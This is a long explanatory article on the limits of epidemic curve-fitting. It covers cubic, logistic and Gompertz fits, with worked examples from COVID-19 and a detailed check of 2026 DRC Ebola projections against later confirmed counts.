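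The council and Hassett both defended the curve as a way to visualise data. The council's post said it was meant to summarise the observed data and make irregular data easier to see. Hassett told the *New York Times*, in remarks that Business Insider repeats, that it was "just a canned function in Excel" that smoothed out the daily swings, and another way of showing IHME's model. He added that nobody had shown it to the president or the coronavirus task force. The National Memo's *Top Trump Adviser's Model Predicts Deaths at Zero by May 15* quotes his denial that he had ever called it his projection. However, the *Washington Post*, as cited by Vice, had reported that officials relied on the cubic fit and other models when deciding about reopening. Larry Kudlow, the president's chief economic adviser, said that the fit had changed nothing.

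The defence is sound for the part of the curve that lies over the data. Reported deaths in the United States followed a weekly cycle, and Lumley agrees that a cubic can help a reader see past it. But the red curve continued past the last observation to the end of May, where there was no data to smooth. Readers could only take that part as a forecast, whatever its maker intended. It also didn't reflect IHME's model, since IHME had just nearly doubled its own forecast, to 134,475 deaths by early August.

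Fitting the cubic to the logarithm of deaths did not make the extrapolation safer. In *How Not to Fit a Trend* (2020), posted on the blog Three-Toed Sloth the same day, the statistician Cosma Shalizi reproduced the curve with a short program and argued that using logarithms did not excuse the fit. Logarithms prevent a cubic's most absurd result, large negative counts, but they turn its eventual plunge into a confident forecast of zero deaths.

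Hassett was not the only one to make a badly wrong forecast from a polynomial curve that had fitted the past well. Fund's *Predicting the course of COVID with a "cubic model"*, a lesson for students of machine learning, describes a professor in Israel who used a polynomial of degree 6 to support the claim that cases would reach zero in May 2020. It also describes an Indian news channel that claimed accuracies of over 94% and 98% for its quadratic and cubic forecasts.

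### Why early counts say little about the ceiling

An S-shaped curve avoids the plunge, because it rises to a ceiling and stays there. The forecaster then has to estimate the ceiling. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why early data are little help, starting from the equation behind the logistic curve:

new cases per day = g × C × (1 − C/L).

Here C is the cumulative count, L is the ceiling and g is the growth parameter. While C is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and the outbreak grows at a rate of about g. Early counts therefore contain plenty of information about g and almost none about L.

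On day 0 the example outbreak has 1,000 cases and 50 new ones, so 50 = g × 1,000 × (1 − 1,000/L). Many pairs of g and L satisfy this equation.

| Growth parameter g, per day | Ceiling L | Count on day −14 | Count on day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 2,000 | 396 | 1,995 |
| 0.075 | 3,000 | 447 | 2,935 |
| 0.060 | 6,000 | 477 | 5,279 |
| 0.055 | 11,000 | 487 | 8,036 |
| 0.050 | None (exponential) | 497 | 20,086 |

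The curves with a ceiling of 6,000, a ceiling of 11,000 and no ceiling differ by at most 20 cases on day −14. Random variation in two weeks of daily counts, with k = 10, has a standard deviation of about 48 cases. To tell these curves apart, a forecaster would have to know g to within a few thousandths, but two weeks of counts give a standard error of about 0.02.

The table is based on the assumption that the outbreak is logistic, with growth slowing in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. Real outbreaks may not slow that way. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a curve that grows exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling, and then slows. Before that point, ceilings of 5,000 and 5 million produce identical counts, so even unlimited perfect data from that period could not distinguish them. Fitting a logistic curve to such data still yields a ceiling,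 but the number comes from the choice of curve.

Sandberg and colleagues also simulated outbreaks person by person. In one pair of simulations, a tenth of the population differed from the rest in immunity and incubation period. The two simulations used quite different settings but produced the same cumulative curve for 18 days, then diverged widely. Something similar could happen if a virus spread first among health workers and then reached the general population.

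*Sigmoids behaving badly* describes another simulation, in which a logistic curve was fitted repeatedly as the outbreak progressed. Until the real inflection point, at about day 20, each fit put the inflection point close to the date of the forecast. A logistic curve has its inflection point at half its ceiling, so a fit that puts the inflection point at today also puts the ceiling at twice today's count. Someone who repeats the fit each week may report each time that growth has just started to slow. The paper recommends treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower limit, unless there is reason to think that growth began to slow very early.

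Knowing more about the disease should improve early forecasts. Sandberg and colleagues tested this with 500 trials, each using five noisy observations from before the inflection point of a logistic curve whose true ceiling was 1. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth parameter was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. These averages are weaker support than they seem because the method assumed at the start that any ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely. The middle of that range is 1, so a method that learned nothing from the data would also have been right on average. The researchers also point out that the estimate from a single trial is far more uncertain than the averages.

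Pandemic forecasts erred in the expected direction. Sandberg and colleagues cite a peer-reviewed forecast from July 2020 that predicted a peak in late October and about 14 million infections worldwide. By the time they wrote, there had been at least ten times as many cases.

### Forecasting the turning point

Transmission models have constants that describe real processes, but they can't fix the date of the peak in advance either. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) built a simple epidemic model in which people enter confinement at one rate and leave it at another. In this model, a lockdown slows growth even when it isn't strict enough to stop the epidemic. In that case, the curve bends for a while and then settles into a slower exponential rise, so a bend does not show that a peak is coming.

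A model fitted to Spain's active cases up to 29 March 2020, two weeks into the lockdown, matched the past data well, but its 95% band for the future included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. The model gave only a 26% chance that the epidemic would peak under the existing measures. Spain reached its peak around 18 April. This does not show that the 26% estimate was wrong, since such events happen about one time in four and Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March. Even after the peak, the counts departed from the most likely forecast within about two weeks, and the date on which active cases would fall below 1,000 remained uncertain by about three months.

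Better data would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues generated a noise-free epidemic from their own equations and fitted the model to its growth phase, and the possible futures still varied widely. With the constants they used, cases double every 1.7 days at first and every 31 days under lockdown, so the epidemic is never controlled. In that model, 0.7% of confined people leave confinement each day. If that rate were below about 0.3%, the epidemic would peak and decline. Early counts are nowhere near precise enough to distinguish the two rates, and a forecaster could hardly measure the rate directly.

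The size of an outbreak may be harder to forecast than its timing. Drake's *Fundamental Limits to the Precision of Early Warning Systems for Epidemics* (2005) mentions research that used seasonal winds to predict when meningitis epidemics would occur, but not how large they would become. For diseases that spread from person to person, Drake thinks precise forecasts of size may be impossible however good the data are.

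### When simple extrapolation works

Extending a trend for a few days is still reasonable. The cubic for the example outbreak was wrong by only 4 cases on day 10, though it was absurd by day 40. Over a week, a method that leaves out transmission loses little accuracy, because most of the people who will appear in the reports are already infected. Extending a trend also takes almost no effort, and most of the US models for state-level cases failed to beat an even simpler baseline.

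Simple extrapolations can be useful even when they turn out to be wrong. *COVID-19 short-term forecasts* (2020), a website that published statistical extrapolations of the counts, suggested that a noticeable drop below the extrapolated line could be a sign that a policy was working.

*A simple model for the total number of SARS-CoV-2 infections* (Blanco, Stafford and colleagues, 2021) argues for quadratic curves after fitting several types of curve to the early COVID-19 counts of 28 countries. From the first ten days of Portugal's data, the exponential curve projected 34 million cases, more than three times the country's population. The quadratic projected 24,957, and the actual count was 23,683. Across all 28 countries, the quadratic never overshot the final day's count by more than a factor of 3.3, while the exponential overshot by a factor of more than 10,000 at least once in 15 of them.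 The Gompertz curve, which is S-shaped, fitted past data better than the quadratic, but many of the upper limits it estimated were unrealistic, and in two countries it could not be fitted.

Blanco and colleagues report that the quadratic forecast total cases accurately 50% of the time up to ten days ahead, and new daily cases 63% of the time within a seven-day window. They counted a forecast as accurate if the outcome fell within a 95% range, so the ranges missed 50% and 37% of the time when they should have missed about 5%. Part of the shortfall arose because the ranges were confidence intervals rather than prediction bands. The comparison of final-day forecasts also favoured the quadratic, because in some countries the final day was the last one before the quadratic stopped fitting well. The study is good evidence that a quadratic forecasts better than unchecked exponential growth over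 several weeks, but not that its ranges are reliable.

For a one-week forecast, it seems best to fit a straight line to the logarithm of new cases over the past two or three weeks, and to set the width of the uncertainty band from past forecast errors. This line cannot give negative case counts, and the forecaster can compare its slope with growth rates from earlier outbreaks. Beyond about two weeks, the forecaster should publish several scenarios instead of extending the line.

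### Warning signs in a fitted curve

Readers can often spot an unreliable fit without any later data, and the easiest test is to remove the last few days and fit the curve again. If the last of the fifteen daily counts in the example outbreak were 84 instead of 50, which is two standard deviations too high, the projected number of new cases would rise by about 80 for the next seven days and by about 575 for the next 28. The one-week forecast would still be usable, but the four-week forecast would mostly reflect that one count.

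During Toronto's second wave of SARS in 2003, the estimated ceiling on cases kept changing after the turning point. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted an S-shaped curve to data up to 25 May, a day after the turning point, and estimated a ceiling of 223 cases, with a range of 200 to 247. The estimate rose to 244 two days later and 271 two days after that, then fell and settled at about 249 in early June, just outside the original range. A forecaster who published only the first fit would not have shown this instability.

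Impossible values are an even clearer sign. Coviz's *Second-Degree Polynomial Curve Fit #1*, which describes a quadratic model on a public COVID-19 tracker, lists as one of the model's faults that the curve may bend downwards although the number of cases can never decrease. Negative new cases and more cases than inhabitants are also impossible. A chart that stops after two weeks may not show such values, so it helps to extend the curve by a few months in both directions. If it shows thousands of cases before the first patient fell ill, the formula describes only the days it was fitted to.

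With an S-shaped curve, the reader should compare the ceiling with today's count. When the data contain no information about the ceiling, a logistic fit tends to put it at about twice today's count, with the inflection point at about today's date. A ceiling only slightly above today's count should be checked against the current pace of new cases and the delay between infection and reporting. Suppose a curve fitted to the example outbreak on day 0, when it has 1,000 cases and 50 new ones a day, has a ceiling of 1,100. At that pace the outbreak would reach the ceiling in two days, but the people who will be reported over the next week or more are already infected.

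## A full check: projections of the 2026 Ebola outbreak

On 18 August 2026, researchers posted a preprint, a paper shared before journal review, with six-month projections for the Ebola outbreak in the DRC. Their data ended on 14 July, when the country had 2,073 confirmed cases, and their projections ran to 14 January 2027. They fitted two S-shaped curves to the cumulative count and made a third projection that assumed new cases would continue at the previous fortnight's average of 47.6 a day.

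| Scenario in the preprint | Mid-August | Mid-October | 14 January | 95% band for 14 January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid containment (logistic curve) | 2,535 | 2,623 | 2,624 | 2,446 to 2,980 |
| Moderate deceleration (Gompertz curve) | 3,031 | 3,787 | 3,942 | 3,519 to 4,668 |
| Persistent recent incidence (47.6 cases a day) | 3,502 | 6,361 | 10,839 | None |

The preprint supplies most of what a written forecast record needs. It gives the quantity (laboratory-confirmed cases), the place, the source (INSP's situation reports), the forecast origin and the nominal level of the bands. The steady 47.6 cases a day can serve as the baseline. The main projections have no bands for the first and third months, and the preprint gives no rule for handling revised data. It appeared 35 days after its forecast origin, so the mid-August projections were for a date that had already passed.

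### The Gompertz curve and its ceiling

The formula for the Gompertz curve is

C(t) = K × e^(−b × e^(−rt)),

where K is the ceiling and b and r are constants. On a Gompertz curve the growth rate starts high and shrinks by the same proportion every day. New cases peak when the total reaches 37% of the ceiling, compared with 50% for a logistic curve, and then tail off more slowly. This makes the Gompertz curve a natural choice for an outbreak that slows early but drags on.

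For the main projection, the researchers give K = 3,954, b = 3.94 and r = 0.0296, with t in days since 14 May. With these values, the growth rate halves every 23 days, and new cases peak at 43 a day on about 29 June, then fall to 40 a day by 14 July. But in the reports behind the projection, new cases in the DRC rose from about 39 a day between 23 and 27 June to about 50 a day between 3 and 14 July.

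The logistic curve had a plainer fault. Its ceiling was only 551 cases above the count on 14 July. At 47.6 cases a day, the outbreak would reach it in less than twelve days, roughly the delay between infection and report, so anyone could have rejected this projection on the day of the last data.

The researchers also compared how well four curves fitted the past, using scores that reward a close fit and penalise extra constants. The Gompertz curve scored best and the exponential worst. But a close fit to 21 past totals did not determine the ceiling. The Gompertz fit in this comparison put it at 3,512, not 3,954, and a third fit put it much lower.

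The third fit was Bayesian and used the same formula, but it assumed negative binomial noise around the curve, which gave the small early counts more influence than least squares does. The estimated ceiling was 2,397. For 14 January, the 95% band ran from 1,948 to 2,839, entirely below the first band of 3,519 to 4,668, so at least one of the two must miss the actual count. The researchers reported both results and the conflict between them.

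The Bayesian band had further problems that could be seen without later data. Its lower limit, 1,948, was below the 2,073 cases already confirmed. The fitted curve also gave 1,883 cases for 14 July, 190 (9%) below the confirmed count, so the forecast would probably stay too low.

Two extra scenarios also started from the wrong case counts. The researchers raised both r and K by 30% to represent a resurgence caused by insecurity, and lowered both by 30% to represent improved control. Changing these constants shifts the whole curve, including its past values, so on 14 July the resurgence curve stands at about 3,530 cases and the improved-control curve at about 910. The improved-control scenario gives 1,525 cases for mid-August, about 550 fewer than the country already had in July.

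### The counts that followed

The date given for each total below is that of the data, not of publication. Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola reports 3,360 cases* (2026) gives the total to 27 July, and WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026) gives the total to 9 August. The next three totals come from ECDC's *Ebola disease outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda* (2026) for 1 September, its page on the DRC alone for 14 October, and its *Ebola disease* (2026) for 16 November. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives the latest total, for 2 December.

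The table compares these totals with the three projections. The Gompertz values are calculated from the published constants. The last column, added for this report, shows a plain exponential that starts from 2,073 and grows at 0.028 a day, the researchers' estimate for 30 June to 14 July.

| Date | Confirmed cases | Logistic | Gompertz | 47.6 a day | Exponential, 0.028 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
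| 27 July | 3,360 | Under 2,535 | 2,548 | 2,692 | 2,983 |
| 9 August | 4,381 | Under 2,535 | 2,932 | 3,312 | 4,293 |
| 1 September | 6,250 | About 2,600 | 3,399 | 4,408 | 8,174 |
| 14 October | 9,277 | 2,623 | 3,790 | 6,456 | 27,248 |
| 16 November | 11,504 | 2,624 | 3,892 | 8,028 | 68,648 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 2,624 | 3,915 | 8,791 | About 107,000 |

All three projections in the preprint were too low on every date. Between 14 July and 16 November, the DRC confirmed 9,431 new cases. The logistic curve projected about 6% of that number, the Gompertz curve 19%, and the steady rate 63%.

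The exponential curve was 88 cases too low on 9 August, after 26 days. Someone who stopped checking that day could have reported a near-perfect forecast. By 1 September the curve was 31% too high, and by 16 November it was six times the real count. The researchers had tried an exponential curve as a stress test and dropped it because its six-month totals were unrealistic, which was the right decision for that horizon.

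Even the match on 9 August was partly luck, because the merger of provincial databases in late July had added several hundred cases at once. Without them, that day's count would have been between 4,010 and 4,080, and the exponential would have been 5–7% too high.

### When each limit fell

A cumulative count hardly ever falls, so a six-month band fails for good once the count passes its upper limit, even if that happens before January.

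The count was 2,536 on 21 July, according to TravelHealthPro. To Vima's *Congo Ebola Cases Surpass 3,000 After Data Review* (2026) reports that the merged data then raised it to 2,905. This was above the Bayesian limit of 2,839. Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola cases top 3,000* (2026) gives the next total, 3,075. This is the total for 24 July, because Xinhua's *DR Congo's confirmed Ebola cases top 3,200* (2026) gives 3,200 for 25 July, including 125 new cases that day. The count therefore passed the logistic limit of 2,980 within ten days of the forecast origin.

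The Gompertz limit of 4,668 cases was meant to hold until January but held for only about a month. Xinhua's *Ebola outbreak reaches 6th province in DR Congo as cases top 4,600* (2026) reported that the government announced 4,665 cases on 14 August, three short of the limit. WHO dates that total to 12 August. Two days after the announcement, the researchers submitted the preprint and the Associated Press gave a total of 5,021.

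| Projection | Figure for 14 January | Count passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Gompertz, upper limit | 2,839 | 22 or 23 July |
| Logistic, upper limit | 2,980 | 23 or 24 July |
| Gompertz, upper limit | 4,668 | Almost certainly 13 August |
| 47.6 a day, central figure | 10,839 | Early November |

The last date is based on allAfrica's *Congo Ebola Cases Surpass 11,000 As Death Toll Reaches 5,387* (2026), which gives 11,042 cases in government data released on 10 November. Reuters' *Congo’s Ebola cases surpass 11,000, government data show* (2026) reported the same milestone. Cases overtook the projection that assumed no slowdown about ten weeks early.

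WHO attributes the large number of cases on 22 July to a data reconciliation (*Disease Outbreak News*, 2026), but the count would have exceeded both of the preprint's upper limits without it. The count rose by 369, from 2,536 on 21 July to 2,905, and some of that rise must be ordinary new cases. Subtracting all 369 still leaves 2,991 on 27 July, just above the logistic limit. With the same subtraction, the count would still have passed the Gompertz limit on about 18 August.

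A more generous correction assumes that all 369 cases dated from before 14 July and that the researchers would have started from 2,442 had they known. Raising the whole Gompertz projection in proportion gives an upper limit of about 5,500. The count was 5,458 on 21 August and 6,250 on 1 September, so it would have passed that limit in late August. The merger therefore made the projection fail only a few days sooner, or a week or so at most.

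### A steady outbreak at a higher level

The steady-rate projection did best because confirmed cases accumulated at a fairly steady rate. After the merger, the DRC confirmed about 79 cases a day up to 9 August, then 81 a day up to 1 September, 70 up to 14 October, 67 up to 16 November and 65 up to 2 December. Of the three futures for the example outbreak, this looks most like steady growth. The steady rate may reflect laboratory capacity as much as transmission, because a testing system that cannot keep up will report a fairly constant number of cases a day however fast the virus spreads.

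The projection got the level of cases wrong. New cases picked up almost as soon as the data ended. WHO's total rose from 2,124 on 15 July to 2,536 on 21 July, or 69 cases a day, before any merger. WHO attributed part of that month's increase to more surveillance and testing, which a curve fitted to past totals could not have predicted.

The same method would have done very well later. In the week to 9 August the DRC confirmed 579 cases, or 83 a day. Continuing at that pace gives 6,283 cases for 1 September, when the actual count was 6,250, and 9,840 for 14 October, which is 563 too many. But 9 August was chosen with hindsight. The method was badly wrong on 14 July, and a forecaster could not have told from the count alone which of the two situations applied.

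If the pace of late November continues, the total on 14 January will be about 15,400.

### Scoring the bands

The final scores won't be available until January, but a minimum can be calculated now. If the DRC reported no further cases after 2 December, the outcome would be 12,550, and each case by which that total exceeded the top of a 95% band would add 40 points to the score.

| Projection | Interval score | Weighted interval score |
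|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Gompertz | 389,331 | 9,873 |
| Logistic | 383,334 | 9,698 |
| Gompertz | 316,429 | 8,143 |
| 47.6 a day, no band | Not defined | 1,711 |

Lower scores are better, and each new case raises them. The bands are between 534 and 1,149 cases wide, but their widths add little to the scores, which are almost entirely penalty. A central figure with no statement of uncertainty scored better than three projections that used bootstrap resampling or Bayesian estimation.

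Much of the overconfidence comes from the bootstrap. The researchers resampled the gaps between the fitted curve and the past totals 1,000 times and refitted the curve each time. This measures how much the ceiling could vary if the outbreak followed a logistic or Gompertz curve. It doesn't account for the possibility that the outbreak follows neither, which was by far the largest source of error at six months. Cumulative totals are also smooth, which narrowed the bands further.

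### The rolling-origin validation

The researchers also tested their method on past data, which few short-term forecasters do. They used rolling-origin validation, which means refitting the model as if at several earlier dates and comparing each forecast with what followed. They cut the data off at four earlier situation reports, fitted the Gompertz curve to the remaining data, and forecast the total for 14 July.

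All four forecasts were too low. The error shrank from 27.0% with data up to report 39 to 5.7% with data up to report 55. The preprint describes the gap as narrowing as more data accrued, but the forecast horizon also got shorter, which generally reduces error with any method. INSP issues one numbered report for each day, so the first forecast was for 22 days ahead and the last for only six.

The percentages also look small because they are calculated from the cumulative count. Report 55 gave 1,792 cases, and the forecast for 14 July was 1,956, or 164 new cases. There were actually 281 new cases, so the forecast missed 117 of them, about two-fifths.

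The table repeats this calculation for each cut-off and adds a baseline that continues the average daily increase between the previous few reports. The preprint does not list the total in report 39, so the first row uses about 1,080, interpolated from neighbouring reports.

| Last report used | Days ahead | Gompertz forecast | Error on the total | Error on new cases | Baseline's error on new cases |
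|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 22 | 1,514 | −27.0% | About −56% | About −18% |
| 44 | 17 | 1,620 | −21.9% | −57% | −17% |
| 50 | 11 | 1,820 | −12.2% | −46% | −15% |
| 55 | 6 | 1,956 | −5.7% | −42% | +13% |

The method's forecasts of new cases improved only a little. They fell short by about 25 cases per day of horizon in the first test, then by 27, 23 and 20 in the next three. These per-day figures are rough, because a refitted curve need not pass through the last reported total, so some of each error may have been there from the first day of the forecast. The baseline had much smaller errors at every cut-off.

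The four tests are also weaker evidence than four independent tests would be, since they all forecast the same count. Still, they correctly suggested that the projections were too low, and the researchers could have used them to make a correction. In the two tests with the longest horizons, real new cases were 2.3 times the forecast. The Gompertz curve projected 958 new cases by mid-August, and multiplying that number by 2.3 raises the projected total from 3,031 to about 4,280. The reported count was 4,665 on 12 August, and the merger accounts for most of the remaining difference.

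The tests could also have shown that the bands were too narrow. The actual total was 37% above the forecast made 22 days ahead, but the six-month band allowed for a total only 18% above the forecast. A band for a horizon eight times as long should have been far wider than the three-week errors.

### How far the authors' warnings go

The preprint acknowledges the systematic under-prediction in its abstract. Its discussion warns that neither S-shaped curve should be treated as an upper bound on future cases, and that the real total might exceed even the Bayesian band. It also says that fitting cumulative counts ignores the correlation between successive totals, and that a national curve can hide flare-ups in one health zone behind declines in others. A reader who heeded these warnings would have planned for the steady-rate scenario or worse.

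The researchers call all their figures conditional planning scenarios, not forecasts. That label is partly justified for the steady-rate projection, which is a simple "what if", but it is harder to accept for the other two. The rapid-containment scenario assumes that cases will level off along a logistic curve, and a hospital or ministry could check that only by looking at the case count, not by measuring something separate, such as how many patients health workers had isolated. The 95% bands around the two curves also make them forecasts.

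When the preprint went online, the counts for the first month were public and already above every mid-August projection. Adding a row to the table of projections to show this would have helped readers most.

### The CDC's scenarios

The scenario projections that Mooring and colleagues at the US CDC published on 5 June were conditional in a stricter sense. They made headlines for one figure, a 65% chance of at least 20,000 cases by 22 August if health workers isolated 20% of patients.

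Their model starts each simulated outbreak with one infected person, who infects a random number of others, who infect others in turn. The researchers kept 500 simulations in which the first death came by 24 April and deaths reached an assumed number by 24 May. From 24 May, they simulated isolating a fixed share of patients, on average two days after symptoms began, and assumed that isolated patients infected nobody.

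Nobody knew how many people had died by 24 May. The DRC had reported 10 confirmed deaths and 223 suspected ones, so Mooring and colleagues ran the model with 50, 100 and 200 deaths. If 70% of patients were isolated, the projected chance of at least 10,000 cases was 6% with 50 deaths and 42% with 200.

At the press briefing, Jason Asher, who heads the CDC's forecasting centre, told reporters, "A scenario is not a forecast." But when they asked which scenario was closest to reality, Satish Pillai, who led the agency's Ebola response, said that the share of patients isolated was unknown and probably towards the lower end (CDC, *Update on Ebola Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*, 2026). A listener could easily have combined the two remarks into a forecast of 20,000 cases.

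The confirmed count of 5,458 on 21 August does not refute the 65% figure, because the share of patients isolated is unknown and the model also counted unconfirmed cases. allAfrica's *Ebola Cases in DRC May Be Four Times Official Tally, Says Who* (2026) reports that in mid-July WHO's emergencies chief, Chikwe Ihekweazu, estimated the true number of cases at two to four times the number found, or more. If the two-to-four ratio still applied in August, there were between 11,000 and 22,000 cases, so the total could have been above or below 20,000.

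Even a certain answer would have been a weak test of the model. Suppose the true number was below 20,000. The model gives this a probability of 35% if 20% of patients are isolated and 83% if half are. The outcome would favour the second scenario by only 2.4 to 1, and it would be unclear whether isolation had been better than feared or the model was too pessimistic.

Deaths allow a slightly firmer check because confirmed deaths are a rough minimum for the true number. The DRC had passed 2,000 confirmed deaths by 9 August. With 70% isolation and 50 deaths at the start, only 10% of simulated outbreaks passed 2,000 deaths by 22 August. That combination looks unlikely, though a larger outbreak in May could also explain the deaths.

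Critics can examine a scenario's assumptions without waiting for the outcome, and ECDC did so on 17 June in its *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026). Its main objection was to the basic reproduction number, for which the CDC's median was 2.51. An analysis of an earlier outbreak of the same virus in the DRC had found 1.37 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 2.02). ECDC also noted that the model left out protective changes in behaviour, such as avoiding the sick, and that its method, which suits the early stage of an outbreak, may overestimate cases over longer periods.

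The first objection is serious but not decisive. The Epiforecasts group, which includes modellers from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, estimated a reproduction number between 1.29 and 3.06 for the 2026 outbreak, a range that includes both values. However, Mooring and colleagues report that fitting the model to the death counts left their assumed reproduction number almost unchanged. The fit therefore did not test the assumption, and the 65% depended heavily on it. They list this uncertainty and the missing behaviour change among their limitations.

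### The Metaculus estimates

The Metaculus question about deaths in Ituri was a full forecast, with a named source, a date and no conditions. The combined estimate of 34 forecasters was 187 deaths by 31 May, and the answer was 301, or 61% more. The published result gives only the central estimate, without a range, so readers can't tell whether the forecasters considered 301 plausible or had all but ruled it out. The question also provides only one observation, like the survey of 18 experts in March 2020.

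In early June, forecasters on a related question estimated that the outbreak would have 1,442 cases by 1 September and 3,680 by its end. The DRC alone had 6,250 confirmed cases on 1 September. On 8 June it had 598, after adding about 43 a day over the previous five days. Continuing at that rate would have given about 4,290 by 1 September, also too low but much closer. As in the preprint, the forecasters expected the outbreak to slow down, and a no-change baseline was more accurate.
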